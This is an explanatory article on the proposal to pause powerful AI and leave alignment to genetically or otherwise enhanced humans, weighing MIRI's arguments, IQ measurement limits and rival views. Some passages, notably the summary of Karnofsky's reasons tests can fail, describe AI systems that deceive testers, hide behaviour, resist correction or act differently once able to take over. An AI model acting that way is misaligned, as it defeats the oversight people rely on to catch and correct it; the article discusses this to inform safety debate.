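# Could smarter-than-human thinkers solve AI alignment where today's researchers have not?

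## What is the proposal, and who supports it?

Human intelligence enhancement, which some authors call human intelligence amplification (HIA), is any method that makes living or future people substantially better at solving problems. For about two decades, a small circle of writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence has argued over whether it could help with AI alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some of them now think alignment is too hard for today's researchers. They propose to halt development of the most powerful AI, make some people much smarter by genetic or other means, and leave the problem to those people. The best-known supporters are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that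 was among the first organisations to work on alignment. The main rival proposal is to have AI systems do the alignment research.

### Why the first attempt might have to succeed

The worry is about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers build modern AI by running a learning procedure on a great deal of data, and they only partly understand the inner workings of the network it produces. Aligning a superintelligence might be manageable if they could instead write its goals in code.

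MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's case, divides the resulting difficulty in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that is safe for a very capable system to pursue. This is hard because a system with only some of humanity's goals may sacrifice the rest. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. *The Problem* treats inner alignment as the more basic problem, because training acts on what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. It compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, but it gave their descendants a liking for sweet and fatty food, which went with good nutrition until people invented junk food.

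Engineers usually get unfamiliar machines to work by letting them fail and then repairing them. AI developers do the same, and it works well for systems too weak to do lasting harm. MIRI worries about problems that first appear in systems strong enough to deceive their makers or resist correction. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a LessWrong essay, reprints a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a time Before an AI could kill its makers from a time After, when it could if it preferred to. Developers have to align the AI Before, in a way that will hold After, under conditions nobody could test. If the alignment fails, there may be no one left to try again. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

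Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the loss of the Mars Observer spacecraft as an illustration. The probe cost $813 million and lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour into the feed lines during the long flight, and that the mixture exploded when the engine restarted. Rocket engineers had decades of experience by then, but they could not retrieve the probe to fix the valve.

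People disagree about how far the comparison applies to AI. Readers of *Irretrievability* gathered earlier objections from three alignment researchers. Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks thinks that AI systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would give their makers some chances to practise. Joe Carlsmith makes the similar point that people can learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that developers could learn something and still not learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what developers learn on weak systems applies to strong ones, which a comparison with space probes cannot settle. Other critics doubt that there will be one decisive moment. If control passes to AI gradually and across many systems,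 no single deployment carries the whole risk.

Anyone who thinks experiments won't be enough to solve alignment has to hope that someone can foresee the problems experiments miss. The researchers' intelligence matters a great deal when the work depends on that kind of foresight.

### What an IQ score means

Discussions of enhancement use IQ terms that are easy to misread. An IQ score is a ranking. A tester counts a person's correct answers, ranks that count among those of people the same age, and converts the rank to a scale with an average of 100. Spread on the scale is measured in standard deviations (SDs) of 15 points each. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. A score of 130, two SDs above average, means that a person did better than roughly 98 in 100 others. It does not mean that the person is 30% more intelligent than average,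 because the scale has no zero and no unit of thinking.

A single IQ score can summarize many abilities because scores on different mental tests are correlated. People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at number series and shape puzzles. Psychologists call the component these scores share general intelligence, or *g*. Writers on AI also use "general intelligence" to mean the broad capacity to learn and reason that nearly all humans have and mice lack. IQ tests measure differences among humans, not the gap between humans and mice.

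The table shows how rare some high scores are. The figures are calculated from the bell curve alone, and the last column assumes that the curve fits a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Level or above | IQ | About one person in | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 44 | 190 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 32,000 | 260,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 billion | 8 |

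The last row, +6 SD, is an extrapolation. A publisher who calibrates a test on 2,000 people can expect two or three to score above +3 SD and none near +6, so no ordinary test can tell an IQ of 190 from one of 175. "+6 SD" is best read as the level of ability that one person in a billion would have if the curve kept its shape that far out. Some supporters of enhancement want to raise many people above that level, where nobody has been able to observe what people can do.

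### Five assumptions

The proposal works only if several things are true together.

1. Greater intelligence finds new ideas. People well above today's best would reach ideas that today's best would not reach by working longer or in larger teams.
2. Alignment lacks such ideas. The main obstacle is missing understanding, more than a shortage of money, staff, computing power or willingness to apply what researchers already know.
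3. A sufficient gain is possible. Some method can raise people's ability far enough, in enough people, without wrecking their health or sanity.
4. The gain comes in time. The enhanced people are grown up, trained and at work before anyone builds a superintelligence.
5. The enhanced people use it well. They work on making AI safe and not on making it more powerful, and those who control AI development act on what they find.

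The plan needs all of these assumptions to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each assumption a four in five chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a one in three chance. Those odds would be poor if the plan had good alternatives, but supporters mostly think the alternatives are worse. Their claims for enhancement are also more modest than the word "solution" suggests. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether such a plan would work. They are more confident that the option deserves much more investment and exploration than it gets.

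### How the idea gained supporters

Yudkowsky originally held a very different position. He founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

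Yudkowsky considered human enhancement at the start of his career and passed it over. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argued that enhancing a human brain would be harder than building an AI, just as scaling up a bird would be harder than building a 747 from scratch. His example was whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. He thought a civilisation able to scan a brain neuron by neuron would already have more computing power than it needed for AI, and probably better cognitive science too. To improve the scanned mind, its engineers would also have to know how the parts of the brain produce intelligence, and by then they could build an AI directly.

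He also did not think enhancement was obviously safer. Evolution has tuned the brain to work within narrow limits, so a large change might drive a person mad, and a mad genius might build a dangerous AI. He expected trouble from regulators, and he noted that even geniuses take years to learn their craft. But he did not claim to be very confident in any of this, and wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

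In 2011 Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum LessWrong, argued for making people smarter before building a superintelligence. He thought that building a safe superintelligence probably takes more intelligence than building an unsafe one.

MIRI meanwhile kept working on alignment directly. It began a new research push in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed". By 2023 Yudkowsky was telling interviewers that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human intelligence enhancement. He still doubted that genetically engineered children would have time to grow up, and he listed enhancement among several "Hail Mary" passes, meaning desperate attempts with little chance of success. The biggest change in his view was that he no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in the time available.

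MIRI stated the new view in two footnotes to its January 2024 strategy update. According to one, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think it should first pursue cognitive enhancement, for example through brain emulation, and let the resulting smarter people solve alignment. In the other footnote, Soares adds that if governments halted AI development, regulators would struggle to judge when it was safe to resume. He argues that officials could oversee emulation and enhancement more easily, because these carry far lower risks and have clearer signs of success, and that the world would still get some of the benefits people want from AI.

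The institute was never unanimous about this. MIRI notes that its staff differ in how much hope they place in alignment research. One reader replied to the update that people without enhancement might still succeed, perhaps within ten years, because so few had tried original approaches.

The 2025 book brought the proposal to a wider public. On its website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares present enhancement as the path they currently find most promising among several the world could explore after a halt. They insist that the halt come first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. They add that readers who dislike enhancement can still support the halt.

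Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has gone furthest in acting on the idea. He spent seven years at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes germline engineering, changes to DNA that a child carries from conception and can pass on. He told his story on a podcast episode, Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). According to a press profile excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anybody is. The project's fundraising page, Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, describes technical alignment as "likely far too difficult" for the current generation. It sets two aims, to delay powerful AI and to speed up the work that would produce smarter people.

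Some funders have taken an interest. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a grant recommender for the fund SFF invites applications from projects that would accelerate human intelligence amplification (HIA). The group of supporters is still small, though, and its members rely on one another's judgement, so their endorsements are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) says his first reason for thinking that enhancement lowers the risk from AI is that Yudkowsky says it does. He adds that nearly everyone else whose thinking on the subject he somewhat trusts also seems to be in favour.

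The reception outside the circle has been cool. In *New cause area*, TsviBT (2026) proposed HIA as a cause on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. One reply objected that children born now would start work too late and called enhancement a "secondary strategy" at best. Another condemned the whole subject as eugenics, and a third warned that the technology's inventors would have little say in how dictators used it. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which criticizes the movement to slow AI, dismisses Yudkowsky's plan as waiting indefinitely for unrelated breakthroughs. It still treats the plan as the sole exception among the movement's proposals, arguing that the other advocates of delay cannot explain why going slower would lead to better decisions.

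### What the supporters hope for

Yudkowsky and Soares hope mainly that smarter people could solve alignment itself, by having more ideas and, more importantly, by recognising their own errors more reliably. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that humans thinking they have a solution is not yet good evidence that they have one. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Science normally survives such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a first critical try at alignment allows no such correction. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they would not.

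Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that minds can work this way. He reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight observational hints, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But he is an awkward example of self-correction, since he also spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they ask for people beyond his level, but then no living or historical example directly supports the claim.

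*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives another advantage of starting with humans. It calls them "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives, can usually follow one another's reasoning, and have some ability to tell kind people from ruthless ones. A modestly smarter person would have the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI that sounds human may be quite different underneath.

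Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on philosophy. His 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is based on the view that getting safely through the creation of human-level and stronger AI will probably require answers to philosophical problems that the current population cannot solve in the few decades he thinks are available. The abilities he wants to strengthen include creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement as well as memory and speed, a much wider range than an IQ test samples. A method that raised test scores without improving judgement would fall short of his hopes, even if it counted as a success on the scale in the table above.

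He also hopes that a smarter society would feel less need to gamble on AI. In tsvibt's view, people justify building very powerful AI by the good things it would bring, such as cures, longer lives, cheap energy and better films. Millions of human geniuses could supply many of those, which would weaken both the motive for building it and the public excuse. A richer society would have more to spend on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. It might also treat its cleverest children better. He suspects that isolation and bullying push some of them towards AI work, though he does not know whether the share is nearer 4% or 40%. AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss a warning if it came from a great many people who were clearly smarter and better informed than them.

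Yudkowsky and Soares hold a version of this hope as a fallback. On If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that enhanced people who failed to solve alignment might still design better policies, treaties and professional rules. They also suggest that rapid progress in science and medicine would leave much less reason to rush.

The social hope relies less on the four assumptions than the technical one does. It doesn't require alignment to be missing an idea, so it could survive if the second assumption is false. It also depends somewhat less on the fourth. In his 2026 exchange with critics, Benson-Tilsen grants that enhanced people would largely miss the critical period if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, but he argues that HIA would still help by showing that nobody needs to risk everything on AI. The weak point is that some people have other motives for building AI. Cures and cheap energy might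 satisfy a public that wants them, but they offer little to a company seeking profit or a government afraid that a rival will get there first. Benson-Tilsen accepts that people may want to build AI for such reasons, and expects only that HIA would make it harder for them to justify the project to everyone else.

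## Can a mind be smarter in kind, and not only faster?

If smarter people only did the same thinking faster, a government could get the same results by hiring more researchers or waiting longer. The case for enhancement therefore depends on what greater intelligence consists of. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster at the work they can do. The summary likens the three, in order, to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes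 and baking better cakes.

Each form suits different tasks. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, but one person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Bostrom calls the tasks a mind can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building another kind of mind. He thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Human enhancement is a plan to solve alignment through indirect reach, by first making people smart enough to do it.

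"Quality" is the hardest of the three to define. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on Bostrom's book, defines it as being at least as fast as a human and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is nearly circular. Bostrom explains it mostly by analogy, comparing humans with other animals and with humans who lack some particular mental ability. Neither comparison shows how a very good researcher would differ from an even better one.

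Being smarter in kind could mean that a person finds ideas someone else would not find in a whole career, but can explain them afterwards. It could also mean that the other person would never follow those ideas, however patient the explanation. The proposal needs only the first kind of difference. It would even be safer if the second kind did not exist, because ordinary researchers and officials could then check an enhanced person's solution before anyone relied on it.

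### Chimpanzees and working memory

The usual argument for differences in kind compares humans with chimpanzees. A million chimpanzees working for a million years would not produce calculus, and no teacher could explain it to them. Yet their brains share the same general plan as ours, at about a third of the size. If evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a physicist mostly by extending an existing design, extending it a little further might produce a mind that can solve problems humans cannot.

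*Superintelligence* credits much of this gap to better brains, but *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the prospects for AI, questions whether humans broke through the limits that other clever animals reached. The essay draws on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which argues that humans owe much of their success to know-how that groups build up over generations. One of Henrich's cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in a part of Australia where the local Yandruwandha people fed themselves well. The explorers had human brains but lacked the local knowledge. As evidence on the other side, Bostrom notes that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills that no ape has, even without a large civilisation behind them.

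Both accounts could be partly right. Chimpanzees raised by humans do not pick up most of human culture, so some difference in the brain has to come first. But perhaps the important change was gaining the ability to learn from others well enough for knowledge to accumulate. That may be a threshold that a species crosses once. Nearly all humans are past it, so more brainpower would bring more ability without another such leap. The chimpanzee comparison shows that differences in kind exist between species, but it is much weaker evidence that they exist between two humans.

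Working memory, which holds what a person is keeping in mind while thinking, has room for about four unrelated items, according to a widely used estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Someone who has to see how six things fit together may therefore keep losing one part while attending to another. One commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that this limit on quantity works as a limit on kind, since it limits which theories a person can entertain.

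People often get around this limit. A chess master sees a familiar group of pieces as one item where a beginner sees six, and a mathematician uses one symbol to stand for a page of reasoning. Writing things down also helps. These methods work very well for ideas that somebody has already understood, but they help less with finding a new idea, because the person looking for it does not yet know which things belong together.

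### Are all humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be smarter than humans in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". They create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and he thinks this process can explain anything that has an explanation. The model is the universal, or Turing-complete, computer. Even a very simple one can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A better machine works faster and stores more, but it can't solve a new class of problems. If minds are like this, people differ in speed, memory and what they have learned, and no human or AI could have a thought that the rest of us could not in principle understand.

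*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short critique, objects that this confuses what is possible in theory with how well real minds perform. Turing-complete computers are equal only if one ignores memory and speed, which are limited in every physical computer. According to the critique, Deutsch's response is that humans could be augmented. This preserves the theory but grants supporters of enhancement most of what they want, since they too think that people should be augmented. Fourmilab's reviewer of the book similarly writes that humans can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building the tools they need, and counts "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the possible tools.

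Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what people could understand given unlimited time from what they can find in a few decades. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation by following the rules one step at a time. At one step a second, a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years, while an ordinary laptop might need a few minutes. The person and the laptop are equals in Deutsch's sense, because both can carry out the same computations, but only the laptop could finish this one within a few decades.

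Finding an idea is also much harder than following it. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first thoughts on gravity to general relativity, and students now learn the theory in a term. This shows that the theory is within ordinary human understanding, but it gives little indication of how long those students would have needed to discover it.

So Deutsch could be right about unlimited time and enhancement could still be worthwhile, because the proposal is about the years before somebody builds a superintelligence. If one researcher would find the missing idea in ten years and another in ten thousand, it makes no practical difference whether we call the gap one of speed or of kind. The practical question is whether the second researcher can close the gap by working with colleagues.

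### When numbers can replace ability

Suppose an idea comes only to someone who has *k* separate considerations in mind at once. To use invented numbers, say that at each attempt an ordinary thinker has each consideration in mind with probability 0.5, and an abler thinker with probability 0.8. If these chances are independent, the ordinary thinker has all *k* in mind with probability 0.5^*k* and the abler thinker with probability 0.8^*k*. In the long run, one abler thinker then succeeds as often as (0.8/0.5)^*k* = 1.6^*k* ordinary ones.

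Let everyone make one attempt a week, 50 weeks a year. The table compares 1,000 ordinary thinkers with a single abler one.

| Considerations needed at once (*k*) | Ordinary thinkers equal to one abler thinker | Average wait with 1,000 ordinary thinkers | Average wait with one abler thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 110 | under 2 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 20 | 12,000 | 21 years | under 2 years |
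| 30 | 1.3 million | 21,000 years | 16 years |

The crowd wins easily on simple ideas, but each extra consideration multiplies the abler thinker's advantage by 1.6. The crowd falls behind at about 15 considerations, and the gap then grows very quickly. The abler thinker has no special faculty in this example. Its moderate advantage on each consideration becomes enormous when an idea requires holding all of them in mind at once. If ordinary thinkers also had a hard limit on how many considerations they could hold, no number of them would be enough above that limit, because each one's chance would be zero.

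The result changes if people can find the idea in pieces. Suppose the 20 considerations form two groups of ten, and each group gives a partial result that people can recognise and write down. The 1,000 ordinary thinkers would then need three or four weeks instead of 21 years. The abler thinker would need about 19 weeks, so the crowd would again be faster. Much of science probably works like this, with researchers publishing partial results that others build on. Greater ability matters most for ideas that people can't find in pieces.

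The example also assumes that the 1,000 thinkers make independent attempts. If they all learned the subject from the same teachers, they may all miss the same consideration, and adding more people like them would not help. In that case an outsider of ordinary ability might contribute more than a genius with the usual training. *Superintelligence 5* makes the related point that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches.

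Wrong ideas are a further problem for the 1,000 thinkers. Suppose one attempt in a hundred produces an idea that is false but convincing. With 20 considerations, they would generate about 10,000 convincing mistakes before they found the right answer. The abler thinker would on average generate fewer than one, even with the same rate of error per attempt. Where experiments are easy to run, a field can test 10,000 ideas and discard most of them. Alignment researchers may not be able to do this if the decisive test comes only once. The abler thinker's advantage would be larger still if, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope on If Anyone Builds It, smarter people also recognise their own errors more reliably.

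In 1957, the physicist William Shockley used similar arithmetic to explain why a few researchers publish far more than their colleagues. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes his model, in which a paper has to clear eight hurdles, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, writing it up and persisting with a journal's demands. A researcher's output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one, so someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish about 26 times as much. But these hurdles come one after another, so colleagues can share them. Readers of the post noted, for example, that a bad writer can work with a good one. They also offered a rival explanation for unequal output, that early success attracts money and attention, which produce more success.

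History gives mixed evidence on how far more people can make up for less ability. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's much larger population of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The reader blamed organisation, because researchers in a field can only notice and absorb so much new work. This could limit the benefits of enhancement too, since researchers who overlook good ideas may also overlook those of enhanced people.

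Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, saw this happen within a few years. The first experiments needed a flake, a few wires and some measurements at low temperature, and they won a Nobel Prize. Soon, a publishable experiment meant stacking several flawless layers, wiring them at exact points and then destroying the base they sat on. If problems get harder as a field matures, we should expect steady output from a growing workforce, and it does not show that the extra people were useless. The same researcher doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank back to its size in 1700. The counts are consistent with both explanations. Later sections cover two better tests, studies of very able people and the recent record of AI-written proofs.

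### Problems outside human concepts

Human minds might be unable to form the idea that alignment needs, which would be a worse obstacle than taking too long to find it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the concept of an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It might notice that the behaviour of matter needed explaining, but it could never conceive of atoms. Matter would always puzzle it because of this limit, even though nothing about matter was mysterious in itself.

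McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but he argues that neither introspection nor perception can reveal that property to us. Introspection shows us experience but not how it is linked to the brain. Perception shows us the brain as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain experience. Inference does not help either, because the concepts scientists introduce to explain what they observe in the brain are physical too.

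McGinn also concludes that greater intelligence would not help. He writes that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will "still be stumped" as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. Any mind that could solve the problem would have to be very different from ours. Supporters of enhancement count the shared human brain as an advantage because enhanced people would inherit our motives, but if McGinn is right, they would inherit our blind spots too.

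There are good reasons to doubt McGinn. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he conflates two different limits. People may be able to state and use a theory without grasping it intuitively. Physicists, for example, calculate very accurately with quantum mechanics while disagreeing about what it means. Claims that a problem is permanently beyond human understanding also have a poor record. John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. It is hard to tell whether humans can never solve a problem or just have not solved it yet.

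McGinn's argument is also specific to consciousness. It would apply to alignment only if solving alignment required explaining consciousness, or something else that human minds cannot understand. Supporters who expect the work to depend on deep philosophical questions, as Benson-Tilsen does, have more reason to worry about this than those who expect it to resemble engineering. Nobody has shown that alignment is beyond human understanding in McGinn's sense. If it were, the enhanced people might still do some good by recognising this and advising everyone to stop.

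### Why "IQ 200" has no settled meaning

Ordinary IQ tests do not reach the levels that supporters have in mind, so they cannot be used to measure how large a gain would turn the ordinary thinker in the example above into the abler one. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 165 Mean*, a page from a test vendor, reports that the current Wechsler test for adults stops at 160, four standard deviations above the mean. The standard Stanford-Binet scale also stops at 160, although that test has a special extended score for higher results.

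Publishers have tried to extend IQ scales further for children. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes a scale for the Wechsler children's test that runs up to 210. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the test's reference sample had any composite score of 150 or more. To check the extended scale, psychologists supplied results from 108 highly gifted children. The highest full-scale IQ among them was 156 on the regular scale and 162 on the extended one. No child therefore scored in the top 48 points of the scale, and those scores are based on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve. On that assumption, one child in 20 million would score 180 or more.

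The Gifted Development Center, which tests and advises gifted children, holds that there are many more highly gifted children than the bell curve predicts. Its view may be skewed, since families bring it the children who score highly. If it is right, a score of 180 is less rare than the publisher's figure implies. Nobody has a large enough sample to tell whether it is right.

"IQ 200" can therefore mean several things. On the modern scale it is 6.7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. In a normal distribution, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, so probably nobody alive does. Some older tests used an SD of 16 points, which makes 200 a +6.25 SD score and more than ten times as common. An even older method divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. That score describes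 how early a child develops and has no clear meaning for an adult. Most of the very high scores attributed to historical geniuses are estimates that biographers and psychologists made without any test.

Better sampling would fix only part of this problem. IQ only ranks people, so the step from 160 to 200 might increase the ability to find new ideas much more than the step from 120 to 160, or much less. A call for people at +7 SD therefore doesn't establish that they could find anything people at +4 SD would miss.

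## Is alignment held back by a lack of insight?

Smarter researchers would help more if alignment is held back by a missing idea than if it is held back by a lack of staff, money or patience. tsvibt says that nobody knows how to make an aligned AI, stop capabilities research (research that makes AI systems more powerful) or cure cancer, among other things, because people don't have the right ideas. But problems can stay unsolved for other reasons. Nobody could send a person to the Moon in 1960, although Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903. By 1960 the engineers mostly needed money and time.

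### The threshold argument

Wei Dai's argument of 2011 tries to show that alignment needs more intelligence without saying what the missing idea is. It has four steps.

1. Below some minimum level of intelligence, people have a negligible chance of building a safe superintelligence.
2. There is also a minimum for building an unsafe one, and humans seem at best barely above it.
3. It would be surprising if the two minimums were the same.
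4. So the minimum for a safe superintelligence is probably higher, and humans are probably below it.

The safe minimum can hardly be the lower of the two, because anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could presumably build an unsafe one by skipping the safety work. But the two could easily be equal, which weakens step 3. Building a painted aeroplane takes no more ability than building an unpainted one, since anyone who can build an aeroplane can also paint it. The safe minimum is higher only if the safety work takes more ability than the rest of the work of building a superintelligence.

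Benson-Tilsen gives examples in which doing good is harder than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Piling up nuclear material until it melts is much easier than getting useful power from it. These examples make step 3 more plausible, but they mostly show that doing good takes more *knowledge* than doing harm, since surgeons differ from other people much more in training than in intelligence.

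Step 2 matters just as much, because the conclusion fails if humans are already well above both minimums. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best researchers score 100 on some scale of ability, and that the safe minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 30 points above the unsafe one. Today's researchers then have a one in 30 chance of being good enough to build a safe superintelligence if the unsafe minimum is 99, and a two in three chance if it is 80.

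In 2011 nobody was close to building a superintelligence, so it was natural to think that humans were barely able to build one. Much of the progress since then has come from using more computing power and data. That suggests AI developers had been waiting for hardware as well as insight, and that the unsafe minimum may be well below the level of today's best researchers. If so, the argument is weaker now than when Dai made it. This won't persuade someone who has separate reasons for thinking that the safe minimum is very high, but their view would then rest mostly on those reasons.

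Dai presented the argument to make part of an intuition explicit. He also used it to answer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2008 that deliberately *not* working on safe AI could help only in a small range of possible situations. Dai thought it quite likely that enhancing people is about as hard as building an unsafe superintelligence, and that building a safe one is much harder. In that situation, he argued, people who try to build a safe one take resources away from enhancement and may help somebody else build an unsafe one first.

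### Weak feedback

In a discussion under the 2025 post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Benson-Tilsen reaches the same conclusion as Dai by arguing that alignment research gets much worse feedback than capabilities research on whether it is making progress. A capabilities researcher can give a system tasks and see whether its scores go up. An alignment researcher needs to know whether a system will keep pursuing the same aim after it becomes much smarter, and its present behaviour does not settle that.

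One reader of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* draws a similar contrast. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure.

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay, finds some comfort in the fact that other sciences, and capabilities research itself, also produce work that is hard to evaluate. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to get better at evaluation, and alignment researchers could borrow their methods. He cautions that mistakes in the other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and that the better methods may arrive too late.

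Even good evaluation of today's systems might not be enough. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, gives four reasons why a system that passes its tests could still be dangerous:

- It may only be good at hiding what it does, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong was when he beat the drug tests.
- It may behave well while humans are in control and differently once it could take over. King Lear could not tell how his daughters would treat him until he had given up his throne.
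- It may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers worry about, so that testing it is like testing a medicine only on mice.
- Its successors may have abilities far beyond human ones, and nobody has any experience of such systems.

The third reason is somewhat weaker now than when Karnofsky wrote. He gave deception as an example of something AI systems could not yet do, but researchers have since caught systems deceiving their testers and can now study the problem directly. The other three reasons still apply, and this development makes the first more pressing.

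Because the feedback is weak and the decisive test may come only once, Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment depends unusually heavily on theory and foresight.

### Work that more people cannot shorten

He also argues that capabilities research speeds up when it gets more resources, while alignment research barely does. Soares's explanation is that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. Researchers with a promising vision tend to set off in a new direction, so Yudkowsky's work does not speed up Christiano's, and a third leader would not speed up either of them. Soares thinks that assistants and support staff might make one such leader about twice as fast. He tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, and none worked.

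In his simplest model, every leader would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years on their own path. The first solution would arrive 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. Real paths would differ in length, so extra people would help a little. Suppose each path takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and all the leaders start together. One leader would need 30 years on average. The first solution would come after an average of 24 years with four leaders and 21 years with 19. If four leaders could divide 30 years of work perfectly, they would finish in seven and a half years.

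Whether this supports enhancement depends on why a path takes 30 years. If it takes that long because the thinking is hard, smarter people might finish much faster. But one reader who agreed with Soares argued that the cause is social: the founders of a new field attract young followers, who at first only add details to the founders' ideas. On this view, serious criticism comes only from a later generation, so a demanding new field needs 30 or 40 years to mature. Greater intelligence would do little to shorten that delay, while a long halt would give ordinary researchers time to wait it out. The stacking argument is therefore a better argument for more time than for smarter people.

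Benson-Tilsen's evidence includes his own conclusion that he was not smart enough for alignment. He adds that people smarter than him have also failed, and that just understanding the problem takes years of working through wrong preconceptions. He doesn't expect others to give this much weight, and he says that success doesn't depend only on being smart. Able people would probably also fail for years if the problem needed a larger field, or if they had chosen an unproductive approach.

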